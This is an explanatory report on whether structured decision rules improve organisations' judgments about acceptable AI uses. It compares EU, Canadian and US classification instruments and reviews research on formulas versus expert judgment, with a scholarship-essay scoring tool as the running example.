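# Do structured decision rules improve judgments about when an AI use is acceptable?

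## What is a decision rule for AI use, and what would make a decision better?

A decision rule for AI use is a procedure that an organisation writes in advance and applies to each proposal to use artificial intelligence. People answer set questions about the proposal, and the answers lead to a verdict. The main forms are flowcharts, scored questionnaires and lists of uses. An AI use, often called a use case, is a particular task given to an AI system in a particular setting, such as ranking job applicants for a hospital. The same system can have both harmless and alarming uses, so the verdict applies to the use, not the system. Governments, companies and schools increasingly rely on such rules where they once judged each proposal afresh. Whether the rules lead to better decisions than case-by-case judgment is an empirical question, but answering it first requires settling what counts as a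 better decision.

### Three ways to decide about one tool

Suppose a charitable foundation receives several thousand scholarship essays from school leavers each year, and a staff member proposes a tool that scores each essay before a human reads it. Similar tools are already in use. AwardSpring sells software that scores scholarship essays against the customer's criteria and leaves the final decision to reviewers. Virginia Tech received a record 57,622 first-year applications and then replaced one of the two people who scored each essay with an AI reader, according to its undergraduate admissions *FAQs* (2025). A second person still steps in when the human and AI scores differ by more than two points, according to the university's announcement of the change (Virginia Tech, 2025).

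The foundation could put the proposal to a committee of five. One member worries about applicants who write in their second language, another about where the vendor stores the essays, and a third points out that last year's awards went out six weeks late. They discuss it and vote three to two in favour. This is case-by-case judgment, in which people weigh the facts with no fixed way of combining them. A different committee, or the same one on another day, might give the worry about language more weight and vote the other way.

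Under structured judgment, the same five people would first agree on a handful of factors, such as the effect on applicants, the sensitivity of the data, the evidence of accuracy and the ease of appeal. Each would rate every factor separately, using only the evidence for that factor, before they discussed the proposal as a whole and voted. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* recommends a protocol of this kind to company boards. The idea goes back to 1956, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had interviewers in the Israeli Army score recruits on six separate traits instead of giving one overall impression. The protocol gives the factors no numerical weights because executives reject a scheme that leaves no room for intuition. The five members may therefore approve the tool despite poor ratings.

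A decision rule removes that last freedom. Suppose the foundation adopts a questionnaire. A use gets two points if its output affects who receives money, one point if it handles personal information about minors, and two more if no person reads each item independently of the AI's output. A use with four or more points gets a full review. The essay tool gets three points if a person reads every essay independently, and five if not. Anyone who gives the same answers gets the same verdict without a vote.

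### What the verdict settles

The foundation's questionnaire determines how much scrutiny the tool gets beforehand, not whether it may go ahead. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a law or policy forbids the use outright, how closely someone must examine it, and whether the organisation should go ahead after any examination. A flat ban on AI that infers applicants' religion from their essays would answer the first, and the committee's three-to-two vote answered the third.

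Most existing rules set how much scrutiny an AI use gets. US federal agencies, for example, must decide whether each of their AI uses is "high-impact", meaning that its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, a high-impact use needs an impact assessment before deployment and must meet minimum risk-management practices (*Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, 2025). The agency's chief AI officer can waive particular requirements based on a written risk assessment specific to the system and its context. Classifying a use or waiving a requirement does not mean that the agency has judged the use to be a good idea.

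The distinction matters when testing a rule. If a full review finds the essay tool harmless, refusing it outright would have been a mistake, but using a questionnaire that sent it to review was not, just as it is not a mistake for a doctor to order a scan that comes back clear.

The kind of question also limits how far decision rules can help. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) revisits the work of the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. Meehl restricted the comparison to questions with a short list of possible answers and thought expertise indispensable for open-ended ones. The choice between full and light review has a short list of answers, but reviewers also spend much of their time on open-ended questions, such as how the foundation should change a tool to make it acceptable.

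### Collecting the facts and combining them

Meehl also insisted on separating the kind of data from the method of combining them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes two ways of combining the same facts, informally in someone's head or by a formula. The combination is mechanical if a fixed formula computes the verdict from the inputs, whoever supplied them and however subjective they are. Grove and Meehl's example is a scale that a researcher named Wittman published in 1941 to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some of its thirty items were plain facts, such as the duration of the illness, while others were highly interpretive judgments, such as whether a patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic". Wittman also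 assigned the weights by judgment, but the scale was still mechanical because it combined the items by a fixed formula.

Rules for AI use are usually mixed in this way. They fix how information is combined but leave people to collect much of it. The result of the foundation's questionnaire depends on whether a person reads each essay independently of the AI's output. If a reader sees a score of 41 at the top of the page and then skims the essay for ninety seconds, one staff member will call that independent reading and another will not. The first answer leads to three points and a light review, and the second to five points and a full review. The formula removes disagreement about weights, but it also turns a small difference of interpretation into opposite verdicts, because no score between three and five is possible.

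A mechanical rule doesn't have to rest on statistics. Recht's example is the tax credit, where a person qualifies or not according to a hard threshold on income and expenses, which can be set without estimating anything from past cases. Recht follows Meehl in calling a rule actuarial only when it is based on how often things happened before. The points in the foundation's questionnaire are not actuarial, because someone chose them for seeming reasonable. This distinction matters when people cite the large literature in which formulas match or beat experts, because much of it concerns formulas that researchers could check against known outcomes.

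### What "better" can mean

The most obvious sense of "better" is validity, the extent to which verdicts match what they are supposed to track. Measuring it requires a reference standard, an answer against which to score the rule. For the federal classification, the standard might be the legally correct class, and for a decision to go ahead, it might be whether the use later harmed anyone. These standards can give different results, since a tool that lawyers correctly place in the high-impact class may never harm anyone.

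A decision rule should be judged by how bad its mistakes are as well as how many it makes. An organisation can allow a use it should have refused or refuse one it should have allowed, and these mistakes are rarely equally bad. Suppose that ten of a hundred proposed uses would do serious harm. Rule A allows three of the harmful uses and blocks five harmless ones, making eight mistakes. Rule B allows one harmful use and blocks twenty harmless ones, making twenty-one. If all mistakes are equally bad, A is much better. If wrongly allowing a use is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing one, B is better, because A's mistakes have a total weight of 32 (three times nine, plus five) and B's have a total weight of 29 (nine plus twenty).

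The same ratio says when to refuse a single use. Refusing is cheaper on average whenever the probability of harm exceeds

*cost of wrongly refusing ÷ (cost of wrongly refusing + cost of wrongly allowing)*,

which here is one in ten. Recht makes the general point that someone has to choose the scoring before the contest begins, and that the choice implicitly determines which procedure comes out best. Recht's name for this is "metrical determinism". Two people can agree on every fact about rules A and B and still disagree about which is better, because they disagree about the nine.

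Wrong refusals are also harder to see, because a useful tool that nobody built doesn't lead to the complaints or news coverage that a harmful one can. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials at German federal, state and municipal agencies about how digital projects win approval. Separate units for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity could veto a project, and approval often took several rounds of redefining its scope. Some officials reported cutting projects down, or censoring themselves, before they involved those units. Six people from one training course cannot show how common this is, but their accounts show that a review process can limit projects in ways its own files will never record.

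Speed therefore belongs on the list, and so does the ability to give reasons. An applicant who loses a scholarship, or an employee whose proposal is rejected, may ask why. "The use scored five, and the threshold is four" is a better answer than "The committee was not persuaded" because they can check it, although they may then ask why the threshold is four. Separate ratings help even without a formula, because an organisation can later find which assessment led to a mistake. MIT Sloan Management Review claims this benefit for its protocol.

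The remaining sense of "better" is reliability, the extent to which different people, or one person on different days, reach the same verdict on the same case. Unwanted variation in these verdicts is called noise. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) describe a customer who accidentally sent the same application file to two offices of a financial services firm. Staff in both offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines, but they returned very different quotes. In a blog post about the article, Collins distinguishes noise from bias using a bathroom scale. A scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy is biased, while one that gives a new reading each time you step on it is noisy.

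Like the biased scale, a questionnaire can be perfectly reliable and still give the wrong answer. One that defines a "decision" as the final signature on an award will pass every tool that only scores, ranks or screens. Ten people who fill it in for the essay tool will all reach the same wrong answer. This is a particular danger of rules, because a badly drafted rule repeats the same mistake every time, whereas a careless committee's mistakes vary.

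### Measuring agreement

Unreliable judgments, however, always include some errors. Suppose three raters each judge whether four AI uses at a college need full or light review.

| AI use | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarship essay scorer | Full | Light | Light |
| Plagiarism detector | Light | Full | Light |
| Opening-hours chatbot | Light | Light | Light |
| Newsletter translator | Light | Light | Light |

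Each use allows three comparisons between pairs of raters, so there are twelve in all. The raters agree in all three comparisons for the chatbot and all three for the translator, but in only one each for the essay scorer and the plagiarism detector. They therefore agree in eight of the twelve, or 67 per cent. If each use has one correct class, at least two of the twelve verdicts must be wrong, one for each use on which the raters disagree, and as many as ten could be.

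Most of the 67 per cent agreement comes from nearly every rater saying "light" nearly all the time. Two verdicts drawn at random from the twelve (ten "light", two "full") would differ in 40 of the 132 possible ordered draws, about 30 per cent. The raters, who could see the actual proposals, differed in 33 per cent of comparisons, slightly worse than random drawing.

Krippendorff's alpha summarizes this in one number, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement among raters to the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives the formula and worked examples. Full agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. A negative value means that raters disagree more than expected by chance. For the table, alpha is 1 − (0.333 ÷ 0.303), or −0.10.

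If the raters instead unanimously send one use to full review and another to light, and split two to one on the remaining two, once in each direction, raw agreement is still eight out of twelve. But the pool now holds six verdicts of each kind, so chance alone would produce disagreement 55 per cent of the time, and alpha rises to 0.39. In Krippendorff's first example, two observers agree on six items out of ten, but alpha is only 0.095. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, therefore judge simple percentage agreement flawed in nearly every important respect.

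A high alpha means little if the test was poorly designed. Hayes and Krippendorff ask for raters who work independently under common instructions, and for cases that are as near as possible to a random sample of those the instrument will meet. Four cases can illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few to judge a rule. Alpha also depends on whether the calculation treats the categories as ordered. When five observers rated newspaper articles on a four-step scale, alpha was 0.76 if a near miss counted as a small disagreement and 0.48 if every mismatch counted the same. Anyone who reports an alpha for risk levels such as low, medium and high therefore has to say which version it is. Both versions measure only reliability, so the ten people who wrongly passed the essay tool could still score a perfect 1.

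### Why organisations want rules

Much of the appeal of decision rules is that they reduce specialists' workload. The number of reported AI uses at eleven US federal agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, while six of the twelve agencies that GAO studied reported trouble attracting and developing people with expertise in generative AI. With a questionnaire, a programme manager can assess the newsletter translator, leaving the few specialists free to assess the essay scorer.

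The other pressure is for consistency. Staff with similar proposals expect the same treatment, and so do the people the tools affect. Managers tend to assume that they already provide it. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes an exercise in which professionals at an insurance company priced identical cases. The median difference was 55 per cent between two underwriters and 43 per cent between two claims adjusters, while executives had expected about 10. Companies do not normally check whether people in the same job are interchangeable, as MIT Sloan Management Review observes, so the variation goes unnoticed until someone submits the same case twice.

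## How do the rules now in use reach a verdict?

Governments already use all the main forms of decision rule. The EU classifies AI systems with what amounts to a flowchart, Canada's federal departments add up points on a questionnaire, and US federal agencies start from a list of uses they must presume are risky.

To apply all of these rules to the scholarship-essay tool, we need to assume a few facts about it. In this example, a language model scores each essay, a person then reads the essay with the score in view, and a panel makes the awards from the readers' marks. The tool receives nothing about an applicant except the essay. The EU law can apply to a private foundation in Europe, but the Canadian and US instruments bind only federal bodies, so for those the example uses a federal department running the same scheme.

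### The EU flowchart

Under the AI Act, the provider classifies the system, and the provider is normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The foundation's vendor would therefore answer the questions, supervised by national authorities. It answers for the system's "intended purpose", which means the use that the vendor itself describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The fullest official guide to answering is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The questions come in this order:

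1. Does the Act cover the product, and is it an AI system?
2. Does it do anything that Article 5 bans?
3. Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under Article 6(1) and Annex I?
4. Does its intended purpose match a use listed in Annex III?
5. If so, does an exemption in Article 6(3) apply, or does the system profile people?
6. Whatever the class, does Article 50 require anyone to tell people about the AI?

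This example assumes that the vendor sells the tool to a foundation in the EU, so the Act covers it. A system counts as AI if it infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A language model that scores essays does this, but a spreadsheet formula that counts their words does not, so the flowchart would end here for the formula.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, followed on 2 December 2026. The essay scorer does none of these things. A version that inferred applicants' emotions from their typing rhythm would need to be checked against the emotion recognition ban, because the Commission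 treats keystrokes as biometric data. Annex I doesn't apply either, because it covers AI in products such as those used in robot-assisted surgery, and only where product law already requires an outside body to assess the product.

The fourth question is harder. Annex III names eight areas and an exhaustive list of uses within them. One of the education entries covers systems that determine access or admission to educational institutions. In its draft, the European Commission gives an automated scholarship eligibility system as an example, reasoning that financial assistance determines whether someone can study. That system uses income, expenses and family size instead of essays, but the reasoning seems to carry over. But the draft also limits the education entries to systems for use within educational institutions or in their context, and a private foundation is not an educational institution.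 Careful readers could disagree about whether a scholarship that pays university fees operates "in the context of" a university.

If the answer is no, the tool probably isn't high-risk. The entry on public benefits covers only public authorities and those acting on their behalf, so it would apply only if, say, a ministry had delegated its student grants to the foundation. Assume the answer is yes.

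Article 6(3) exempts a listed use from the high-risk class if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past human decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The Commission wants providers to interpret these exemptions narrowly, and the essay scorer fits none of them. Giving a score involves a value judgment, so the task is not narrowly procedural. The tool scores the essay before anyone has read it, so there is no finished work to improve and no past decision to compare. It also does more than prepare for an assessment, because it evaluates the individual case. The Commission's example of preparation is a tool that points a benefits officer to the relevant legal provisions.

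The answer could change if the readers marked every essay first and the tool then flagged marks that departed from their usual pattern. The tool might then qualify as a detector of deviations, provided that it proposed no new scores and a person properly reviewed whatever it flagged. The draft exempts a similar tool that checks instructors' grading, but not a recruitment tool that also evaluates the interviewers' personal characteristics, because that is profiling.

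None of the exemptions apply to a tool that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their ability, reliability or likely behaviour. Scholarship essays are full of personal data, so if the foundation takes the score as a sign of an applicant's promise, the tool profiles applicants. It is less clear whether scoring only spelling and paragraph structure counts as profiling.

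Having a person read every essay makes little difference. In the European Commission's view, human involvement cannot change what a system is for, so it cannot take that purpose off the list. It can help show that a task is preparatory, but a provider can't obtain an exemption just by adding a human check. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the high-risk class. On the assumed answers, the essay scorer is therefore high-risk. Nobody has estimated how much harm it would do, and the flowchart has no step for doing so. An exempted system may also carry some risk.

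The result could differ if the foundation had no specialist vendor and its staff pasted essays into a general chatbot. Under the general part of the European Commission's draft, a system is high-risk if its provider markets it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's own examples promote them. If the provider has clearly excluded them, the foundation may take on the provider's obligations because it has changed the system's purpose.

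Vendors that claim an exemption assess their own systems, but they must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that amendments in 2026 simplified the required information but kept the registration. National authorities can overturn a classification and fine a vendor that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk requirements.

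Article 50 is a separate check that applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It is meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with AI, and it has applied since 2 August 2026, as Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*. Applicants never interact with the essay scorer, so Article 50 presumably adds no requirements here. It would add some for a chatbot that answered their questions about deadlines.

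The high-risk verdict has no immediate effect. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the high-risk obligations, partly because the technical standards were late. The obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The classification guidelines are still a draft, and the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission has promised to adopt the guidelines by the end of the year.

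### The Canadian score

Canadian federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* for their automated decision systems. The online questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps a department takes to manage it. The answers place the project at one of four impact levels, and the level determines some of the safeguards the department must adopt, including the type of peer review and how far people must be involved in decisions.

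The risk questions fall into six areas. The last column of the table uses assumed totals for the essay tool to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Essay tool (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 95 |

The essay tool scores 95 points out of 169, or 56 per cent, which puts it at Level III, "high impact". Level I covers scores up to 25 per cent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75, and Level IV from 76 upwards. These published bands leave small gaps between whole percentages. A project with 85 points scores 50.3 per cent, so its level depends on rounding.

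The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, privacy and fair procedure, such as audit trails and ways for applicants to challenge a decision. They carry up to 77 points. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of these, which means 62 points or more, the raw risk score falls by 15 per cent; otherwise it doesn't change. With 62 points, the essay tool's score falls from 95 to 80.75, which is 48 per cent, and the tool drops from Level III to Level II.

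The discount therefore depends only on whether the mitigation score reaches the threshold. A department gets no credit for raising its score from 20 to 61, and no further credit for raising it from 62 to 77. The discount also lowers a project's level only if its raw score is already fairly close to a lower band. For example, it moves projects from Level III to Level II only if their raw scores are from 87 to 99. A project with the maximum 169 points keeps 85 per cent of them after the discount and remains at Level IV.

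The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat allows a system's level to change only through a new assessment with updated information, so carrying out the safeguards required at a level does not by itself lower it. Departments must complete one assessment at the start of the design phase and another before the system goes into production. The essay tool could therefore be rated Level III at the first and Level II at the second, if the team earned enough mitigation points in between.

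If the answer to a question is unknown, the department should, under the instructions, select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department that doesn't know whether it has an audit trail gets no credit for one, but not for risk questions, where the lowest score means the least risk.

Suppose the vendor won't explain how it trained the model, and the missing answers would have added eleven of the essay tool's 95 points. The score falls to 84, or 49.7 per cent, and the tool drops to Level II even though it has no safeguards. The missing information has lowered the level as much as 62 points of mitigation would have.

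The Secretariat does not explain this instruction. It may want to avoid penalising teams for gaps that are normal at the start of a project, and the second assessment gives them a chance to fill those gaps. It also tells departments to answer every question and have documentary evidence ready. But a vendor can keep refusing to disclose something well after the design phase. The department could instead calculate the score twice, first giving the unknown answers their lowest possible scores and then their highest. Here the totals would be 84 and 95, showing that the level depended on what the vendor was withholding.

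### The US presumption list

US federal agencies classify their AI uses under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies on the president's behalf. The memorandum counts a use as high-impact when the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on interests such as civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to education, housing, credit or employment. It does not define "principal basis" further.

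To make the definition easier to apply, OMB adds fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, forecasting crime, screening job applicants for federal posts and deciding requests for critical federal benefits. Education appears in the definition but not in the list. An agency's scholarship scheme would come under the list only if a scholarship were a "critical" benefit, and this example assumes the agency decides it is not.

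That decision does not settle the matter, because OMB says that the list is not exhaustive and that agencies should base their final decisions on the definition. (The memorandum refers them to Section 6 for the definition, but it is in Section 5.) But the decision does affect the paperwork. An official who concludes that a listed use isn't high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary with its justification. The memorandum does not require this for unlisted uses. If two managers had the same doubt about how much people relied on an AI score, and both concluded that its use was not high-impact, the one who screened job applicants would have to write down why, while the one who screened scholarship essays might not.

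The presumption is also oddly worded. It covers uses in the fifteen categories where AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Taken literally, this would require an agency to settle the hardest part of the definition before the presumption applied. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) takes a more practical approach in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). An agency first checks whether the use belongs to a listed category. If so, the use counts as high-impact unless documented facts show that the AI's output is not a principal basis for any relevant decision.

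OPM analyzes seven common uses of AI in hiring. The one closest to the essay tool is rating, ranking or scoring candidates. OPM presumes this use to be high-impact, but typically doesn't consider the output a principal basis if each score can be traced to the agency's own scoring plan and the candidate's answers, so that an official can check how it was produced. The official must also review the whole application and justify the result from that record. If nobody can trace the score, or the AI is the sole scorer and the official has no reviewable basis for certifying its results, the output is likely to be a principal basis even if a human signs off on it.

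By analogy, the verdict on an AI tool that scores scholarship essays depends on the workflow. If the reader sees a bare score of 41 and then skims the essay, the score is the main basis for the decision and the use is high-impact. If the tool scores each criterion separately and quotes the passages it relies on, while the reader studies the essay and records an independent mark with reasons, the same software is probably not high-impact.

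However, it is hard to check OPM's condition that the official be someone who would have reached the same result from the source documents alone. A file can record the reasons a reader gave, but not what the reader would have thought without seeing the 41.

OPM concludes that all seven uses are typically not a principal basis for a decision, though for most of them this conclusion depends on conditions that are strict on paper. OPM opens its memorandum by warning that agencies may be harming federal hiring by failing to adopt AI, so the table comes from an office with a stated interest in adoption. OPM also states that its views are not official OMB determinations and that each agency remains responsible for its own determinations.

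Besides completing the impact assessment, an agency with a high-impact use must test it before deployment, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, give people a way to appeal and let users send feedback. One of the two ways to avoid some or all of these requirements is a waiver, for which the chief AI officer must find in writing that the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. OMB does not allow the officer to delegate this power, and requires a report within 30 days and a new certification every year.

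Pilots are also exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt in or out where possible. The agency should still follow the practices where practicable. OMB sets no number for "limited". A trial on 300 essays in one award round would presumably qualify, but a trial on half of all essays for three years is harder to judge.

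### Where people still have to judge

All these instruments leave people with a good deal of judging to do, though in different places.

| | EU | Canada | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies | Usually the vendor | The department | The agency |
| Main judgment | Whether the purpose matches a listed use | Answers to 106 questions | Whether the output is a principal basis |
| Effect of an independent human reader | Cannot take the use off the list | Changes only the answers that concern it | Can take the tool out of the class |
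| When in doubt | Interpret exemptions narrowly | Choose the lowest-scoring answer | Presume listed uses are high-impact |
| Essay tool, on assumed facts | High-risk | Level III, or II with 62 mitigation points | High-impact if readers lean on the score |

The row on human readers matters most in practice, since adding a person is the obvious response to worries about an AI tool. An American official could have good reason to redesign the workflow so that people read the essays independently, because this might reduce the agency's obligations. The same redesign in Europe would leave the tool on the list. The European class is therefore easier to determine from documents, because nobody has to find out how carefully people read, but it is also less sensitive to how much influence the AI has.

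The instruments also respond differently to mistakes. In a flowchart, a single wrong answer can send a case down the wrong branch. Suppose a vendor faces four disputable questions and gets each one right nine times in ten. If the errors are independent, it answers all four correctly only 66 per cent of the time (0.9 to the fourth power), although some wrong turns will still end in the right class. The Canadian score depends less on any single answer. With a raw score of 95, a mistake of two or three points on one question does not change the level, and it takes a combined error of about eleven points to lower the result to Level II. Near a boundary, however, one point is enough to change the level, and errors do not cancel out if the whole team is optimistic about its own project.

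The US test depends mostly on how people interpret "principal basis", and those people may know the workflow well but also want the tool. The EU relies on vendors, who have a similar interest and may never see how a customer uses the product. A few researchers have run experiments on how consistently people answer such questions.

### Who chose the lists and weights

Only Canada assigns explicit weights. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says it weighted each question by the level of risk that the question introduces or mitigates. It developed the tool from best practices and consulted public institutions, academics and civil society. It does not mention a sample of past systems or any comparison between scores and later harm. The weights are therefore closer to the points in the foundation's questionnaire than to Meehl's actuarial formulas, although far more people were consulted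 on them.

Data questions carry 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for impact, which covers effects on people's rights, health, finances and the environment. A project that scored zero on impact and the maximum on everything else would reach 117 points, or 69 per cent, and be rated Level III. A project that scored zero on data and the maximum on everything else would reach 114 points and could not rise above Level III either. Real projects are unlikely to score like this, but the examples show that when a rule simply adds points together, a high score on one kind of risk can make up for a low score on another. Giving data a third of the total is a judgment, and the published explanation does not show how the Secretariat arrived at it.

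The European list also weights uses, but more crudely, since a listed use counts fully and an unlisted one not at all. A tool that helps award a small scholarship can fall in the same class as one that decides university admissions. The EU's legislators chose the entries, and the European Commission describes the list's eight areas as particularly susceptible to risk. The Commission must review the list every year and can add or remove uses under conditions set in the Act.

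OMB drew up the American categories without giving reasons for individual entries. Its memorandum, M-25-21, aims both to reduce "bureaucratic restrictions" and to protect the public, but OMB does not explain how it balanced these aims in choosing what to list. M-25-21 replaced an earlier memorandum on the same subject, and a later administration could change the fifteen categories in the same way, without a vote in Congress.

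## Why do simple rules often predict better than experts?

The best-known argument for relying on rules like Canada's points or the American list comes from psychology. Their publishers do not report checking these rules against past cases, but psychologists have spent seventy years comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas. Many of the formulas are very crude, yet they have usually done as well as the experts or better. Most of these studies are about predicting what will happen to a person, such as a student's grades or a new employee's performance. In medicine, experts and formulas are more evenly matched.

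### Meehl's count and its successors

The debate began with Meehl's 1954 book. In passages quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counts between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion are. In all but one, the formula's predictions were about as accurate as the clinicians' or more accurate. In this literature, a clinician is anyone who makes a prediction in their head from the facts of a case, including student counsellors and prison psychiatrists as well as doctors.

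In one of the studies, Sarbin followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their first-term marks by putting their rank at school and their score on an aptitude test into an equation fitted to an earlier class. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, predicted the same marks. They had the same rank and score, along with further test scores, an eight-page form each student had filled in, and an interview.

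Correlation measures how closely predictions match results, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. The clerk's predictions correlated 0.70 with the marks of the 89 women and 0.45 with those of the 73 men, while the counsellors' predictions correlated 0.69 and 0.35. With so few students, these differences could easily be due to chance, so the study counts as a tie, although the counsellors spent far more time on their predictions.

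Burgess used an even simpler method on 1,000 parole cases from three Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the nature of the crime and the length of the sentence, gave each equal weight, and counted how many pointed towards success on parole. The method's predictions of failure were right 69 per cent of the time, against 30 and 51 per cent for two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success, at 85 and 80 per cent against 76. But they could set doubtful cases aside, so their figures probably cover the easier cases. Burgess did not report how often they did this.

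Meehl was cautious about what these studies proved. Little was known about how skilled the clinicians were, and some researchers had tested an equation on the same people whose data supplied its weights, which overstates the equation's accuracy. Only five of the studies gave results for individual clinicians, so averages could have hidden a very good one. Nearly all the studies involved predicting success in education or training, a return to crime, or recovery from a serious psychosis.

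*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared formulas with clinicians across 136 studies. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and clinicians did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In about half, the two performed similarly. In a later preface to his 1954 book, Meehl put the clinicians' share lower, at no more than 5 per cent. These results suggest that formulas rarely do much worse than clinicians, but often their only advantage is that they are cheaper.

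### Hiring and admissions

The gap looks larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples of workers and students from 17 studies. It included only studies that compared formulas with expert judgment in predicting the same outcome from the same information, though the experts often had additional information. With one possible exception, the formulas used nothing the experts lacked.

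The formulas' predictions correlated 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 for the experts, who knew the jobs and organisations in question. The correlations for formulas and experts respectively were 0.31 and 0.16 for results in training, 0.42 and 0.36 for advancement at work, and 0.58 and 0.48 for grades. They were almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.46, for other academic outcomes such as completing a degree. For a firm that hires three applicants in ten, Kuncel and colleagues estimate that having experts rather than a formula combine the information about applicants loses about a quarter of what the selection system contributes to good hiring.

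Some of the formulas' lead comes from the way researchers fit them. Weights fitted to one group of people partly reflect chance patterns in that group, so the formula predicts less accurately for a new group. Before any correction for this, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a group of 38 students, where faculty ratings reached 0.74 and the formula 0.54. Under the strictest correction, the formulas' lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not do better on either. Sarbin's Minnesota students appear in both Meehl's count and this one, so the second review is not entirely independent confirmation of the first.

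### Weights that nobody fitted

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) explains why a crude tally like Burgess's can work without carefully fitted weights. In one example from 1969, faculty in Dawes's department, psychology at the University of Oregon, rated 111 graduate students admitted over the previous few years. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with the 1969 ratings. A formula with fitted weights for test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38 on students outside the group used for fitting. Adding the three inputs, after putting them on a common scale, reached 0.48. The committee's figure is the least reliable of the three because its rating scale changed from year to year and Dawes could use only 23 of the students.

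Dawes and Corrigan compared five studies in this way. For each study, they also built 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each input raised or lowered the score. Better grades, for example, always raised it. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula copying each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
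|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

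On average, even the random formulas matched or beat the judges in every study. Equal weights beat the judges in every study, and they beat the fitted weights in three of the four studies that tested fitted weights on new cases.

Simple rules often predict better than experts partly because adding up several weak signals makes a stronger one. Suppose three standardized inputs each correlate 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another. The correlation of their sum with the outcome is the total of the three correlations divided by the standard deviation of the sum, which is 0.9 ÷ √4.2, or about 0.44, compared with 0.3 for any single input.

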